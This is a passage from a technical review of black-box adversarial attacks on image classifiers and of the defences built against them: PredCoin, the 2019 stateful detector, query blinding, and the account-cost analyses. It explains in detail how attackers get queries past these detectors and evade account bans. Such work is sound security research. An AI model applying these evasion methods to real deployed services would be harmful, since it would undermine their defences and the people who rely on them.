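But the squared length has mean $k\beta^2\|\nabla\|^2$. With $k=100$ and $\beta=0.05$, the length is about half of $\|\nabla\|$ and almost never comes within 10% of it, although the theorem implies that it almost always does. According to the formula, accuracy improves as $\beta$ shrinks, but the length goes to zero. Ilyas and colleagues state a comparable bound for NES in the limit of a small radius, where the radius cancels because the estimate is divided by it. Neither bound covers the direction of the estimate or accounts for the curvature that makes a wide radius harmful.

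Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients at different sampling radii, changed the image along each estimate, and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. An untargeted attacker wants to increase this loss. At any given false positive rate, a larger radius got more queries past the detector but raised the loss less. They did not run complete attacks, so the result doesn't show how many extra rounds would make up the difference.

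The loss of quality is unsurprising given the scale of the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, queries with $\beta=0.05$ lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.8 from the current attack image. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 allows the adversarial example to lie at most 2.8 from the original, also in $\ell_2$ distance. The attacker is therefore averaging the slope over a region about as wide as the one the attack can search.

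## PredCoin: queries optimised against a trained detector

PredCoin, the 2021 defence by Guo and colleagues, judges each query alone, by how confident the classifier is about it. It keeps no record of past queries, so spacing queries out does not in itself help an attacker. Guo and colleagues objected to stateful detectors because nobody had shown that ordinary users never send similar images, and because an attacker may own many accounts. PredCoin is meant only for hard-label attacks.

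### How the detector recognises a query

The system has two networks. The first, $\mathcal C$, is the protected classifier, which computes a probability for every class just as it would without a defence. The second is the query detector $F_Q$. Its only input is the three largest of those probabilities, sorted from high to low, and it outputs two scores that add up to 1. PredCoin flags the query if the first score, $y_Q^1$, is at least a threshold $\gamma$, so lowering $\gamma$ can flag more queries.

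Guo and colleagues first tried a detector that takes the image as input. On CIFAR-10 it was right at most 71% of the time, perhaps because a gradient-estimation query looks almost identical to an ordinary image. The classifier's output probabilities separate queries from ordinary images much better. HopSkipJump draws its queries around a point on the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are tied by definition. Most ordinary images have one clear leading class, so $F_Q$ in effect detects near-ties.

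To train the detector, Guo and colleagues took ordinary images and, for each one, a query that HopSkipJump would send while attacking it. The network learned to tell the two sets of probabilities apart. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with queries from other attacks too, including Sign-OPT, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, and the Sign Flip Attack (SFA), which changes the signs of randomly chosen entries in the perturbation. The false positive rate was 2.16%. Detection coverage was between 97.5% and 97.6% for HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and SFA, and 91.2% for the Boundary Attack. The detector thus also works on attacks it was not trained on, which makes sense if all of them work close to the boundary.

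### Answering with a coin flip

An unflagged query gets the classifier's own answer. For a flagged query, PredCoin returns the winning class half the time and the runner-up the other half. Near a boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, this swap reverses the answer $\phi_b$ that HopSkipJump multiplies by the direction $u_b$. The expected value of each flagged term is then

$$\tfrac12\,\phi_b u_b+\tfrac12\,(-\phi_b)\,u_b=0,$$

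so the average no longer points anywhere in particular.

Random answers hurt the attack more than rejections would. If the detector misses 2.4% of the queries, a batch of 100 returns about two of the classifier's real answers, but the attacker can't tell which they are. Any given answer has a 48.8% chance of being reversed. By the formula for flipped labels in the previous section, the whole batch carries less information than one real label. If the detected queries were rejected instead, the attacker would receive only the real answers and could rely on them.

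PredCoin reduced the classifier's accuracy for ordinary users by 0.17 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.36 on GTSRB (German traffic signs), 1.16 on CIFAR-10 and 6.31 on ImageNet. Since PredCoin changes only half of the flagged answers, it must have flagged at least 12.6% of ordinary ImageNet images. With 1,000 classes and 73% accuracy, the ImageNet classifier produces many near-ties even on ordinary images.

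The threshold that produced these results is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues found that the defence worked best with $\gamma$ between about 0.09 and 0.3. They recommend choosing it by binary search, but their code presumably differed from the printed search, which raises $\gamma$ whenever the accuracy loss is acceptable. Raising $\gamma$ reduces that loss further, so the printed search would end with $\gamma$ close to 1, where the detector flags almost nothing.

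### Results against unmodified attacks

Guo and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and measured the median distance between the original and the final image. The table gives this distance after 50,000 queries, first without PredCoin and then with it.

| Dataset and norm | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | SFA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.60 → 4.17 | 1.34 → 7.26 | 2.29 → 3.16 | 1.51 → 2.43 |
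| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.13 → 1.12 | 0.10 → 1.52 | 0.13 → 2.40 | 0.09 → 0.43 |
| GTSRB, $\ell_2$ | 0.62 → 2.57 | 0.37 → 4.71 | 0.70 → 5.38 | 0.45 → 1.55 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 2.71 → 10.18 | 0.91 → 9.20 | 2.30 → 39.05 | 0.84 → 7.21 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.351 → 0.565 | not tested | 0.251 → 0.554 | 0.186 → 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.017 → 0.074 | not tested | 0.003 → 0.055 | 0.006 → 0.043 |
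| GTSRB, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.072 → 0.258 | not tested | 0.017 → 0.166 | 0.031 → 0.169 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.030 → 0.166 | not tested | 0.003 → 0.126 | 0.006 → 0.122 |

PredCoin increased the distance in every case, by a factor of between 1.4 (SFA on MNIST under $\ell_2$) and about 47 (SFA on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$). HopSkipJump performed best overall and gained most from extra queries. On CIFAR-10, its median $\ell_\infty$ distance fell from 0.065 after 30,000 queries to 0.043 after 50,000. This is below the common perturbation budget of 0.05, so the attack still succeeded on at least half of the images, although PredCoin made it need far more queries.

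Success is also harder to define here than usual. If the final image lies in the flagged zone around the boundary, the service gives it a wrong label only about half the time. An image that $\mathcal C$ still classifies correctly can also get a wrong label if it is flagged and the coin flip changes its label. This may be why Guo and colleagues measured very small distances, at most 0.16, when they made the threshold so strict that PredCoin flagged nearly everything.

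### The search for queries that pass

In the first of their adaptive attacks, Guo and colleagues looked for gradient-estimation queries that $F_Q$ doesn't flag. The attacker has a boundary point $x_t$ and a random direction $u_b$, and solves

$$\delta_b=\min\big\{\delta\ \big|\ y_Q^1<\gamma\ \text{ and }\ x_t+\delta u_b\in[0,1]^d\big\},$$

$$\text{where}\quad (y_Q^1,\,y_Q^2)=F_Q\big(\overline{\mathcal F}(x_t+\delta u_b;\theta)\big).$$

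Here $\overline{\mathcal F}$ stands for the three largest probabilities that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the query. The score $y_Q^1$ is the detector's confidence that the query belongs to an attack, and $y_Q^2$ is its confidence that the query is ordinary. The condition $y_Q^1<\gamma$ means that the query passes the detector, and the other condition keeps all $d$ pixel values in the legal range. The search is one-dimensional because the direction stays fixed. The attacker moves outwards along it until the query passes or a pixel value leaves the range. Taking the smallest $\delta$ that meets both conditions keeps the sampling radius as small as possible.

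The attacker in this test knows how PredCoin works and has the trained weights of $F_Q$, but this is not enough to solve the problem because the detector takes probabilities as input, and a hard-label service doesn't return them. Guo and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would get them. An attacker who had them would hardly need HopSkipJump, since the gap between the two largest probabilities gives the size of the margin that HopSkipJump tries to work out from labels.

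Guo and colleagues tried the search on 1,000 boundary points from CIFAR-10. On average, only about 6% of the directions had a distance at which the query passed. They then built the search into HopSkipJump and SFA and ran both under each norm. The paper reports the attack success rates only as plotted curves. Guo and colleagues describe the adaptive version as much worse than the original attack in most cases, with SFA under $\ell_2$ as the exception.

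The 6% may have less to do with the detector than it seems. Suppose that ten of the 3,072 values in $x_t$ are exactly 0 or 1. Even the smallest step then leaves the legal range unless the direction points inwards at all ten, which only one random direction in 1,024 does. Pictures with a white background or a black shadow have far more than ten such values. Attacks normally handle this by clipping, which sets any value that overshoots back to 0 or 1. If Guo and colleagues applied their formula literally, without clipping, many directions failed for a reason unrelated to $F_Q$. They do not report how many directions failed each condition.

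### Too few queries, or too wide a radius?

Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result to the gradient estimate averaging over only the few distinct queries that pass, and to those queries needing a large $\delta$, which makes the estimate inaccurate. They did not test either explanation separately.

An attacker could probably fix the shortage of queries. If the attacker can run the detector, as the test assumes, trying a direction offline takes computation but no queries. The attacker could restore the full batch by drawing about 1,700 directions and sending the 100 that pass.

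Even a batch of six may be better than it sounds, provided that it really is $F_Q$ that does the filtering. Near a flat boundary, a query leaves the zone of near-ties soonest if its direction points steeply across the boundary, and these are the most informative directions. In $d$ dimensions, the component of a random direction along the true gradient is roughly a standard Gaussian number divided by $\sqrt d$. Its average size is $0.80/\sqrt d$. If only the steepest 6% pass, all of them have components above $1.88/\sqrt d$, with an average of $2.27/\sqrt d$. For a batch of $n$ label answers with average component $m/\sqrt d$, the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is about $m\sqrt{n/d}$ as long as it is small. On CIFAR-10 this gives:

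- 0.14 for 100 ordinary queries ($m=0.80$);
- 0.035 for six ordinary queries;
- 0.10 for the six steepest queries out of 100 ($m=2.27$).

By this calculation, the detector discards 94% of the queries but reduces accuracy by less than a third, so the loss of queries alone should not ruin the attack.

However, the calculation assumes a flat boundary, and the second explanation depends on the boundary not being flat. Guo and colleagues support this explanation by citing the theorem that HopSkipJump's expected estimate becomes exact as $\delta$ goes to zero. The theorem does not imply that a larger $\delta$ is useless, so the strength of the explanation depends largely on how large $\delta$ has to be.

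PredCoin probably forces the attacker to use a very large query radius $\delta$. On CIFAR-10, a query at radius $\delta$ typically moves only $\delta/55$ towards or away from the boundary. Let $D$ be the distance from $x_t$ to the original image, and suppose that the flagged zone ends halfway between them. A query in a typical direction then needs a radius of about $28D$ to leave the zone, and even one at the threshold of the steepest 6% of directions needs about $15D$. Nobody has measured where the zone ends, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, the boundary would have to stay almost flat over a distance many times larger than the perturbation the attacker is trying to shrink. Early in an attack, when $D$ is still large, the zone is probably a smaller fraction of $D$, which would make the problem less severe.

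So the radius seems the better explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Guo and colleagues report no values of $\delta_b$ and no comparison between estimated and true gradients. Two runs against the undefended network would have settled the question, one with six-query batches at the usual radius and one with full batches at the radii that pass.

Another possible cause, which they do not discuss, is that the optimisation covers only the gradient-estimation queries and not the boundary search before them. The last steps of that search fall right next to the boundary, where PredCoin flags nearly every query and answers at random. A wrong answer there puts $x_t$ in the wrong place, and the directions around it are then of little use even if they pass the detector. An attacker would need to protect the boundary search as well.

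### Why SFA under the ℓ2 norm might differ

Guo and colleagues attribute the exception to SFA having a more effective gradient-estimation step under $\ell_2$, but SFA has no such step. In *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), each round of the attack uses two queries. One tests a slightly smaller perturbation with some random noise added. The other tests the current perturbation with a few signs reversed, typically about 0.1% of them at first. The attack keeps each change only if the image still has a suitable label.

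An attack of this kind has no batch-averaged estimate that a wide radius could distort. If most candidates fail, it makes fewer moves. This might explain why SFA would cope with the detector better than HopSkipJump, but it doesn't explain why SFA did better only under $\ell_2$, since the accept-or-discard rule is not tied to either norm.

The difference could arise because unmodified SFA was already weak under $\ell_2$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed SFA for $\ell_\infty$, and *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists possible weakness under $\ell_2$ among SFA's shortcomings. Against PredCoin on CIFAR-10, unmodified SFA had a median $\ell_2$ distance of 2.42 after 30,000 queries and 2.40 after 50,000, so it had almost stopped improving. HopSkipJump reached 0.43. An adaptive SFA could therefore be "not worse than the original" and still be a weak attack, and it is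 hard to tell whether it was without numerical success rates.

### What a better search could try

A single failed attack by a defence's own designers is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, and this one covered only one dataset, two attacks and one search method. It still shows that moving outwards along random directions is a poor way to get past $F_Q$. A more thorough search over $\delta$ would not change that, because the formula already picks the smallest radius that passes, and a larger one would normally give a worse estimate. Only clipping could add many candidates to the search.

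The attacker has more freedom in choosing directions. Besides drawing more of them, an attacker could favour those close to the previous round's gradient estimate, which are more likely to cross the boundary steeply. The attacker could also use smoother noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues draw SFA's random changes at a lower resolution and enlarge them to the full image size, which makes their attack more efficient. Noise drawn at 8 by 8 pixels in three colours has 192 dimensions instead of 3,072. If the gradient lay entirely among these smooth patterns, the radius needed to leave the flagged zone would be four times smaller. Real gradients lie only partly among them, so the reduction would be smaller.

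PredCoin is harder to fool than most trained detectors in one respect. $F_Q$ receives only three numbers, so an attacker cannot exploit it with a pattern of pixels that leaves the probabilities unchanged. To get a query near the boundary past $F_Q$, the attacker would have to find a near-tie that it mistakes for an ordinary image, for example one in which three classes have almost equal probabilities. Someone with the detector's weights could check every possible combination of the three numbers offline, but Guo and colleagues do not report such a check.

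*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) tests a simpler defence built on the same idea, but the test is even less demanding. The defence has no trained detector and adds noise to the outputs whenever the largest probability is below a fixed threshold. Aithal and Li point out that a hard-label attacker can't avoid the decision boundary. With a threshold of 0.3 on ImageNet, the success rates of four targeted hard-label attacks fell from 90–100% to zero. The adaptive attackers had a larger query limit or a different step size, and neither made much difference for most attacks. But neither change is designed to evade detection, since neither keeps the queries above the confidence threshold.

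### Asking the same question several times

The other adaptive attack by Guo and colleagues targets the coin flip instead of the detector, and it worked. The attacker sends every gradient-estimation query $k$ times. If the printed algorithm is read with answers coded as 0 and 1, a query counts as misclassified when at least one of its $k$ answers is wrong. A flagged query on the correct side of the boundary gets $k$ correct answers with probability $2^{-k}$, or about 3% for $k=5$, so nearly all flagged queries count as misclassified, whichever side of the boundary they are on.

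This gives the attacker a new, almost noise-free boundary at the outer edge of the flagged zone, on the side of the original image. HopSkipJump can follow it like any other boundary. PredCoin's protection faded as $k$ increased, and Guo and colleagues concluded that it no longer disrupted the gradient estimate once $k$ reached 5. Repeating a query also reveals the detector's decisions, because an image gets two different answers only if PredCoin flagged it.

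Guo and colleagues raise two objections to this attack. The first is that the resulting images get a wrong label only half the time. This is a limitation, though it may matter less to an attacker who can submit the image twice. The second is that repeated queries are easy to detect, but detecting them requires a record of past queries, which PredCoin was designed to work without.

They also propose a countermeasure that replaces the coin with a fixed rule. PredCoin adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and swaps the answer to a flagged query depending on whether the last digit of the sum is even or odd. Identical images then always get identical answers, so repeating a query gains nothing. The accuracy loss was about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.71 on ImageNet. The repeated-query attack failed against this version for every $k$ they tried, except with SFA under $\ell_2$, which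 again did well. However, their attacker sent exact copies. Changing one pixel by a single step in each copy would probably change the last digit and bring back the random answers, which the attacker could then combine as before.

Only PredCoin's designers appear to have published attacks on it. The strongest known result against the original version is therefore their repeated-query attack. Nobody seems to have tested the countermeasure against slightly altered copies of a query.

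## Similarity encoding and query blinding: the 2019 test of stateful detection

Repeated queries work against PredCoin because it keeps no record of earlier ones. The stateful detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed in 2019 records each account's queries, so an attacker has to make related queries look unrelated. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and the best avoided almost two thirds of the possible alarms. Four years later, Feng and colleagues beat the detector with fewer resources and without disguising their queries. Their attacks needed few queries and between 2 and 21 accounts.

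### How the detector compares queries

The detector compares images using a similarity encoder, a neural network that turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 256 numbers. Images that look similar should get similar numbers. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity because shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixel values, even though it looks the same to a person.

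Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images. A positive pair is an image $x_i$ and an altered copy $x_p$, and a negative pair is two unrelated images $x_j$ and $x_n$. If $e$ is an image's encoding, the training minimises the contrastive loss

$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2+\max\big(0,\ m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term pulls the copy's encoding towards the original's. The second pushes the encodings of unrelated images apart until the distance between them reaches $m=\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. The altered copies came from eight transformations, including small rotations, brightness changes and noise. The first blinding attacks used the same eight transformations with the same settings, so the encoder had been trained on the changes they made. Other attacks used stronger settings or a learned transformation, neither of which was included in the encoder's training.

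For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history and averages their distances. If the average is below the detection threshold, the service bans the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if one user sent them all. Feng and colleagues report a threshold of 1.44. The false positive rate applies to varied photographs, not to near-identical ones such as the surveillance stills that Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) give as an example in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

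The choice of 50 neighbours is a compromise. At a fixed false positive rate, the threshold rises steeply with the number of neighbours $k$ until $k$ reaches about 50, then more slowly. A higher threshold catches queries that lie further apart, but a larger $k$ also lets the attacker send more queries before the first possible alarm.

### At most one alarm in 51 queries

The detector needs 50 stored queries and clears them after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector* (2019), a reimplementation from Huawei, follows the same rules and also deletes the query that caused the alarm. Li and colleagues saw the first alarm after 52 to 54 queries on average.

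Chen and colleagues judged each attack by the number of alarms it triggered, which is also the number of accounts it used up. That number depends on both how well the queries evade detection and how many queries the attack needs. Comparing it with the maximum possible number of alarms, which is the number of queries divided by 51, separates the two effects.

Unmodified attacks did not evade detection at all by this measure. The Boundary Attack and the hard-label version of NES both set off the maximum number of alarms, which for NES was 6,377 in 325,200 queries.

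### Wider spacing and fewer samples

Hard-label NES needs so many queries because it has to estimate probabilities from labels. It starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original. For each gradient estimate, it picks $n=4$ points around the current image by adding Gaussian noise of size $\sigma=0.001$. It then queries $s=50$ copies of each point, adding uniform noise of up to $\mu=0.001$ per pixel value to each copy. It estimates the target label's probability at each point as the share of copies that get that label. Each gradient estimate takes 200 nearly identical queries.

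Chen and colleagues first increased $\mu$ to 0.064, which raised the average distance between a point and its copies from 0.032 to 2.32. They describe the attack as still reasonably successful at that radius with a limit of 5 million queries, but their table gives a success rate of only 15% for uniform noise of this size. The wider spacing was also too small to escape detection, since even a simplified detector that compares raw pixels has a threshold of 5.07 at the same false positive rate.

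They then cut $s$ from 50 to 2. A gradient estimate now takes eight queries, so the attack image moves about six times within 51 queries, where before it would not have moved at all. The probability estimate becomes very crude, however, because two labels can only give 0, ½ or 1. With uniform noise and a limit of 200,000 queries, one attempt in 100 succeeded, and it still set off the maximum number of alarms.

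### Blinding a query by altering the image

Query blinding takes its name from blind signatures, a cryptographic method in which someone signs a message without seeing it. The attacker wants the classifier's answer for $x$ without sending $x$, and uses two functions. A blinding function turns $x$ into one or more altered images,

$$b(x;\omega)=\{x'_0,\dots,x'_n\},$$

where $\omega$ is a random choice and every altered image lies at least some minimum distance from $x$. A revealing function then estimates the answer for $x$ from the answers for the altered images:

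$$r\big(f(x'_0),\dots,f(x'_n)\big)\approx f(x).$$

Most of the experiments use only one altered image, and the attacker takes its label as the label of $x$. This makes sense if the alteration, such as a slight increase in brightness, doesn't change the label the classifier assigns.

Chen and colleagues built this into NES by replacing the uniform noise around each point with one of the eight transformations, keeping $s=2$. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The first eight rows of the table use settings meant to move an image by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 2.32, and the next three use stronger settings meant to move it by 5.10. The last row uses a learned transformation. The query and alarm counts are averages over successful attempts.

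| Blinding method | Success | Queries | Alarms | Queries ÷ 51 | Alarms if the detector compares pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, up to ±0.064 | 1% | 15,695 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Shift, up to 0.45 pixels | 4% | 6,714 | 131 | 132 | 131 |
| Rotation, up to 3.2° | 7% | 10,175 | 198 | 200 | 199 |
| Pixel values scaled by up to 17% | 27% | 12,567 | 246 | 246 | 246 |
| Crop and resize | 7% | 6,132 | 119 | 120 | 119 |
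| Brightness, up to ±0.09 | 55% | 13,503 | 264 | 265 | 263 |
| Contrast | 23% | 11,197 | 219 | 220 | 219 |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Brightness, up to ±0.204 | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 480 | 60 |
| Pixel values scaled by up to 36% | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast, stronger | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 375 | 85 |
| Auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 263 | 12 |

Brightness was the most successful simple transformation because it improved the attack itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that some transformations give a better estimate of the label probabilities than noise does. Brightness did not help the attack evade detection. It triggered 264 alarms in 13,503 queries, the maximum possible, and every other simple transformation came within two alarms of the maximum.

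The complete failure of Gaussian noise may be partly due to its settings. The listed noise size is 0.095 per pixel value, which moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.3, more than twice the intended 2.32. If the listed size is right, the attack with Gaussian noise had a much harder task than the others in its group.

The encoder's advantage appears at the stronger settings, where the pixel-comparing detector missed most of the attacks' queries. The encoder still raised the maximum number of alarms, four to eight times as many as the pixel-comparing detector. The brightness attack's success rate fell from 55% to 43%, and its successful attempts took almost twice as many queries. This fits the pattern that more distant queries give worse gradient estimates.

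Averaging only over successful attempts understates how many accounts weak attacks use. A failed attempt that runs to 200,000 queries at the maximum alarm rate uses about 3,900 accounts. An attacker can give up earlier, but the unmodified Boundary Attack, which always succeeded and used 288 accounts, still seems a better choice than NES with brightness changes.

### Learning the transformation

For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to do the blinding. An auto-encoder is normally a network that reproduces its input. Theirs, $\alpha(x;\omega)$, takes a random value $\omega$ as well as an image, and should produce very different images for different $\omega$ without changing the label. Its loss is

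$$\ell(x)=H\big(f'(\alpha(x;\omega)),\,f'(x)\big)-c\,\min\big(\|\alpha(x;\omega_1)-\alpha(x;\omega_2)\|_2^2,\ T^2\big).$$

Here $f'$ is a substitute classifier that the attacker trains on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when $f'$ produces the same output for the blinded image as for the original. The second term rewards distance between two blinded versions of one image, up to a limit $T$. Chen and colleagues set $c=1$ and tried values of $T$ from 2 to 20, then chose 10 because it fooled the detector best. The attacker in this test therefore had some feedback from the real detector.

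NES with this auto-encoder succeeded in 76% of attempts. Its 13,400 queries set off 97 of a possible 263 alarms, so it avoided 63% of them. This is the only attack in the table that substantially evaded the full detector. It avoided 95% of alarms from the detector that compares pixels, which is unsurprising because the loss rewards distance in pixels.

The obvious next step is to reward distance between encodings instead. The encoder's weights are secret, but the attacker can put a substitute encoder into the loss. Chen and colleagues name this as future work and suggest that the defender could respond by training the encoder against such an auto-encoder. The attack would depend mainly on how well the substitute imitates the real encoder, which the 2019 experiments do not establish. The reported 97 alarms are therefore better read as the result of a first attempt than as the fewest an attacker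 could trigger.

### Choosing blinded queries that lie far apart

Random blinding sometimes produces two nearly identical images, and this happens more often as the number of queries grows. An attacker can avoid this by recording past queries and redrawing any new one that is too close to an old one.

Chen and colleagues found a better method. The attacker generates many blinded candidates in advance and builds a graph in which each candidate is a point and a line joins any two whose distance is below the threshold. The attacker then needs a large independent set, a set of points with no lines between them. Finding the largest one is computationally infeasible in general, but simple approximations produced sets about twice as large as those from drawing and rejecting candidates one at a time.

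This condition suits a detector that reacts to any single close match. It is stricter than necessary against a detector that averages over 50 neighbours, because a query can have a few close neighbours and still pass. The attacker also measures distance in pixels, without access to the encoder. Chen and colleagues say the filtering still reduced alarms, but they give no separate figures for it.

Filtering can do little for a transformation with only one adjustable number. All brightness-shifted copies of an image lie on a straight line. With shifts of up to ±0.204, the line is about 22.6 long and fits only five copies spaced 5.07 apart. With shifts of up to ±0.09, it fits two. Noise has thousands of independent directions, so many more copies fit, but it gave the worst success rates.

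### The Boundary Attack and a local substitute

The Boundary Attack performed poorly with every change. With steps large enough to evade the similarity encoder, it no longer converged. Drawing its random steps from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics, cut the success rate from 100% to 40% and raised the number of alarms to 609. Brightness blinding cut success to 2%. The attack adjusts its step size to the shape of the decision boundary, and the answers for altered images made it shrink its steps too early. With the auto-encoder, it succeeded 61% of the time and set off 240 alarms in 34,200 queries, again avoiding about 64% of the maximum possible number of alarms.

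Another attempt used only distant queries. The attacker samples points around the original image, with enough noise that they should not look related, and asks the service for their labels. The attacker also adds points very close to the original and assumes, without querying them, that they share its label. A small network trained on both sets becomes a local substitute for the classifier. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and hopes the result also fools the real classifier.

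Chen and colleagues gave this hybrid attacker the best sampling distance, which a real attacker would not know. The targeted version failed because too few samples fell into the target class. The untargeted version succeeded in 14% of attempts, with 82 alarms in 8,192 queries, about half the maximum.

An attacker who has the training data can do better without any queries. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained their own network on the same images, built adversarial examples on it, and sent them to the undefended classifier. The classifier misclassified 73.8% of the examples made with a simple one-step attack, compared with 7.8% of ordinary images.

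To cover this gap, they propose combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made on several other networks. This reduced the error on the one-step examples to 14.4% but raised the error on ordinary images to 14.6%. The hybrid attack then succeeded in 5% of attempts, but the Boundary Attack still succeeded in 95%, with 391 alarms.

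### Extrapolating from two distant queries

The detector was meant for services that return only labels. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that suggests it would do worse if the service returned scores. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length one and sends two images, $x+Ru$ and $x+(R+h)u$, where $R$ is large and $h$ is small. From the two scores $y_0$ and $y_1$, the attacker extrapolates back to the score at $x$:

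$$\hat f(x)=y_0+\frac{R}{h}\,(y_0-y_1).$$

The algebra is right if the score changes at a constant rate $g$ along $u$. Then $y_0=f(x)+gR$ and $y_1=f(x)+g(R+h)$, so $y_0-y_1=-gh$. Multiplying this difference by $R/h$ gives $-gR$, and adding that to $y_0$ gives $f(x)$.

Errors in the scores are a serious problem, however. The formula can also be written as

$$\hat f(x)=\Big(1+\frac Rh\Big)y_0-\frac Rh\,y_1.$$

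If each score may be wrong by up to $e$, the result may be wrong by up to $(1+2R/h)\,e$. If $R=5$, $h=0.05$ and the service rounds scores to two decimals, so that $e=0.005$, the error can reach about 1, the whole range of a probability.

Curvature adds an error even when the scores are exact. If the score has a constant second derivative $q$ along $u$, the extrapolated value is off by $-\tfrac12\,q\,R(R+h)$. Making $h$ smaller hardly helps, because the error then approaches $-\tfrac12\,qR^2$.

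This is awkward for NES, which depends on tiny differences between the scores of neighbouring points. If the attacker draws a new direction for every point, the curvature errors vary and can be larger than those score differences. Using the same direction for two neighbouring points would cancel most of the error, but it would also put their queries close together again. Chen and colleagues propose averaging over several directions. They report that this kind of attack lets score-based NES succeed against their detector, but they give no numbers.

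The attack exploits the averaging over 50 neighbours. The two queries of a pair are almost identical, but one neighbour at distance zero lowers the average of 50 distances by only 2%. The other neighbours can lie far enough away to avoid detection. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so queries at radius $R$ from the same image are about $1.4R$ apart in pixel distance.

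A detector that flags any single close match, like the general detector Hooda and colleagues analysed, would catch the second query of every pair. If it rejected that query, the attacker would have only $y_0$ and could not extrapolate. The attacker could separate the pair by setting $h=R$, which would also reduce the largest scoring error to $3e$. But the curvature error would double, and the second query would lie twice as far from $x$.

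### What a ban gives away

An attacker can't ask the service for an image's encoding, but a ban reveals that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. In the simplest test, the attacker opens an account, sends 51 chosen images and sees whether the account is banned. This gives one bit of information per 51 queries.

Chen and colleagues worked out a more efficient version. After the first 50 queries, the attacker sends images that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing a ban, and notes which one does. An account then lasts about 68 queries and yields 5.6 bits. They expected learning the encoder this way to take thousands of accounts.

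Their calculation maximises information per query, although accounts are supposed to cost the attacker more than queries. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 per query, the same formula gives 11.4 bits per account, which is twice as much, and each account takes about 1,050 queries. Imitating a whole encoder would still take many accounts. Estimating a single number takes very few, because ten bits are enough to locate it to within one part in a thousand. Feng and colleagues later built an attack that learns such numbers from rejected queries.

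The defender can make the signal less precise by delaying bans. If the service closes accounts only when their query count reaches one of a fixed series of values, each 10% higher than the last, a ban reveals at most 6.7 bits for users who send up to about a million queries. The delay gives the attacker up to 10% more queries per account, so the auto-encoder attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97.

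### The price of an adversarial example

An attacker could also avoid bans by waiting until the service deletes old queries. If the service stores them for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker using the auto-encoder attack would have to wait 97 times, once for each alarm, which adds up to more than a year for one image. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending unrelated images. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand, compared with $20 for the attack alone. The unrelated images could also cause false alarms, up to ten per 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

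Buying more accounts is probably simpler. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) proposes measuring an attack's cost as a small fee for every query plus a much larger one for every flagged query. In that paper, a query is flagged when a content filter classifies the image as forbidden, but the formula also works for bans. At one ban per 51 queries and $1.50 per thousand queries, the accounts cost more than the queries if each account costs more than about eight cents. At a dollar per account, the unmodified Boundary Attack of 2019 costs about $310 per image and the auto-encoder attack about $117.

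### Two to 21 accounts

Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against the detector on CIFAR-10 in 2023. The figures below include about 50 queries and one account for a preliminary test, in which the attacker sends one image repeatedly until the service bans the account, then sends it again from a second account. If the second account gets a normal answer, the service probably keeps a separate history for each account. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its noise from fewer dimensions.

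| Attack | Answers | Goal | Norm | Success | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | scores | untargeted | $\ell_\infty$ | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| NES | scores | targeted | $\ell_\infty$ | 100% | 861 | 18 |
| SurFree | labels | untargeted | $\ell_2$ | 100% | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary | labels | untargeted | $\ell_2$ | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| QEBA | labels | targeted | $\ell_2$ | 100% | 948 | 19 |
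| HopSkipJump | labels | targeted | $\ell_2$ | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

None of these attacks hides its queries. As in 2019, the number of accounts is close to the number of queries divided by 51, and only the number of queries has changed. Square needed only about 17 queries after the preliminary test, so on average it finished before the detector could make its first comparison.

Part of the gap comes from whether the classifier returned labels or scores. NES needed 325,200 queries with labels in 2019 and 861 with scores in 2023. Chen and colleagues warned that services returning scores would be harder to protect, so the 2023 results for NES and Square do not contradict their claims.

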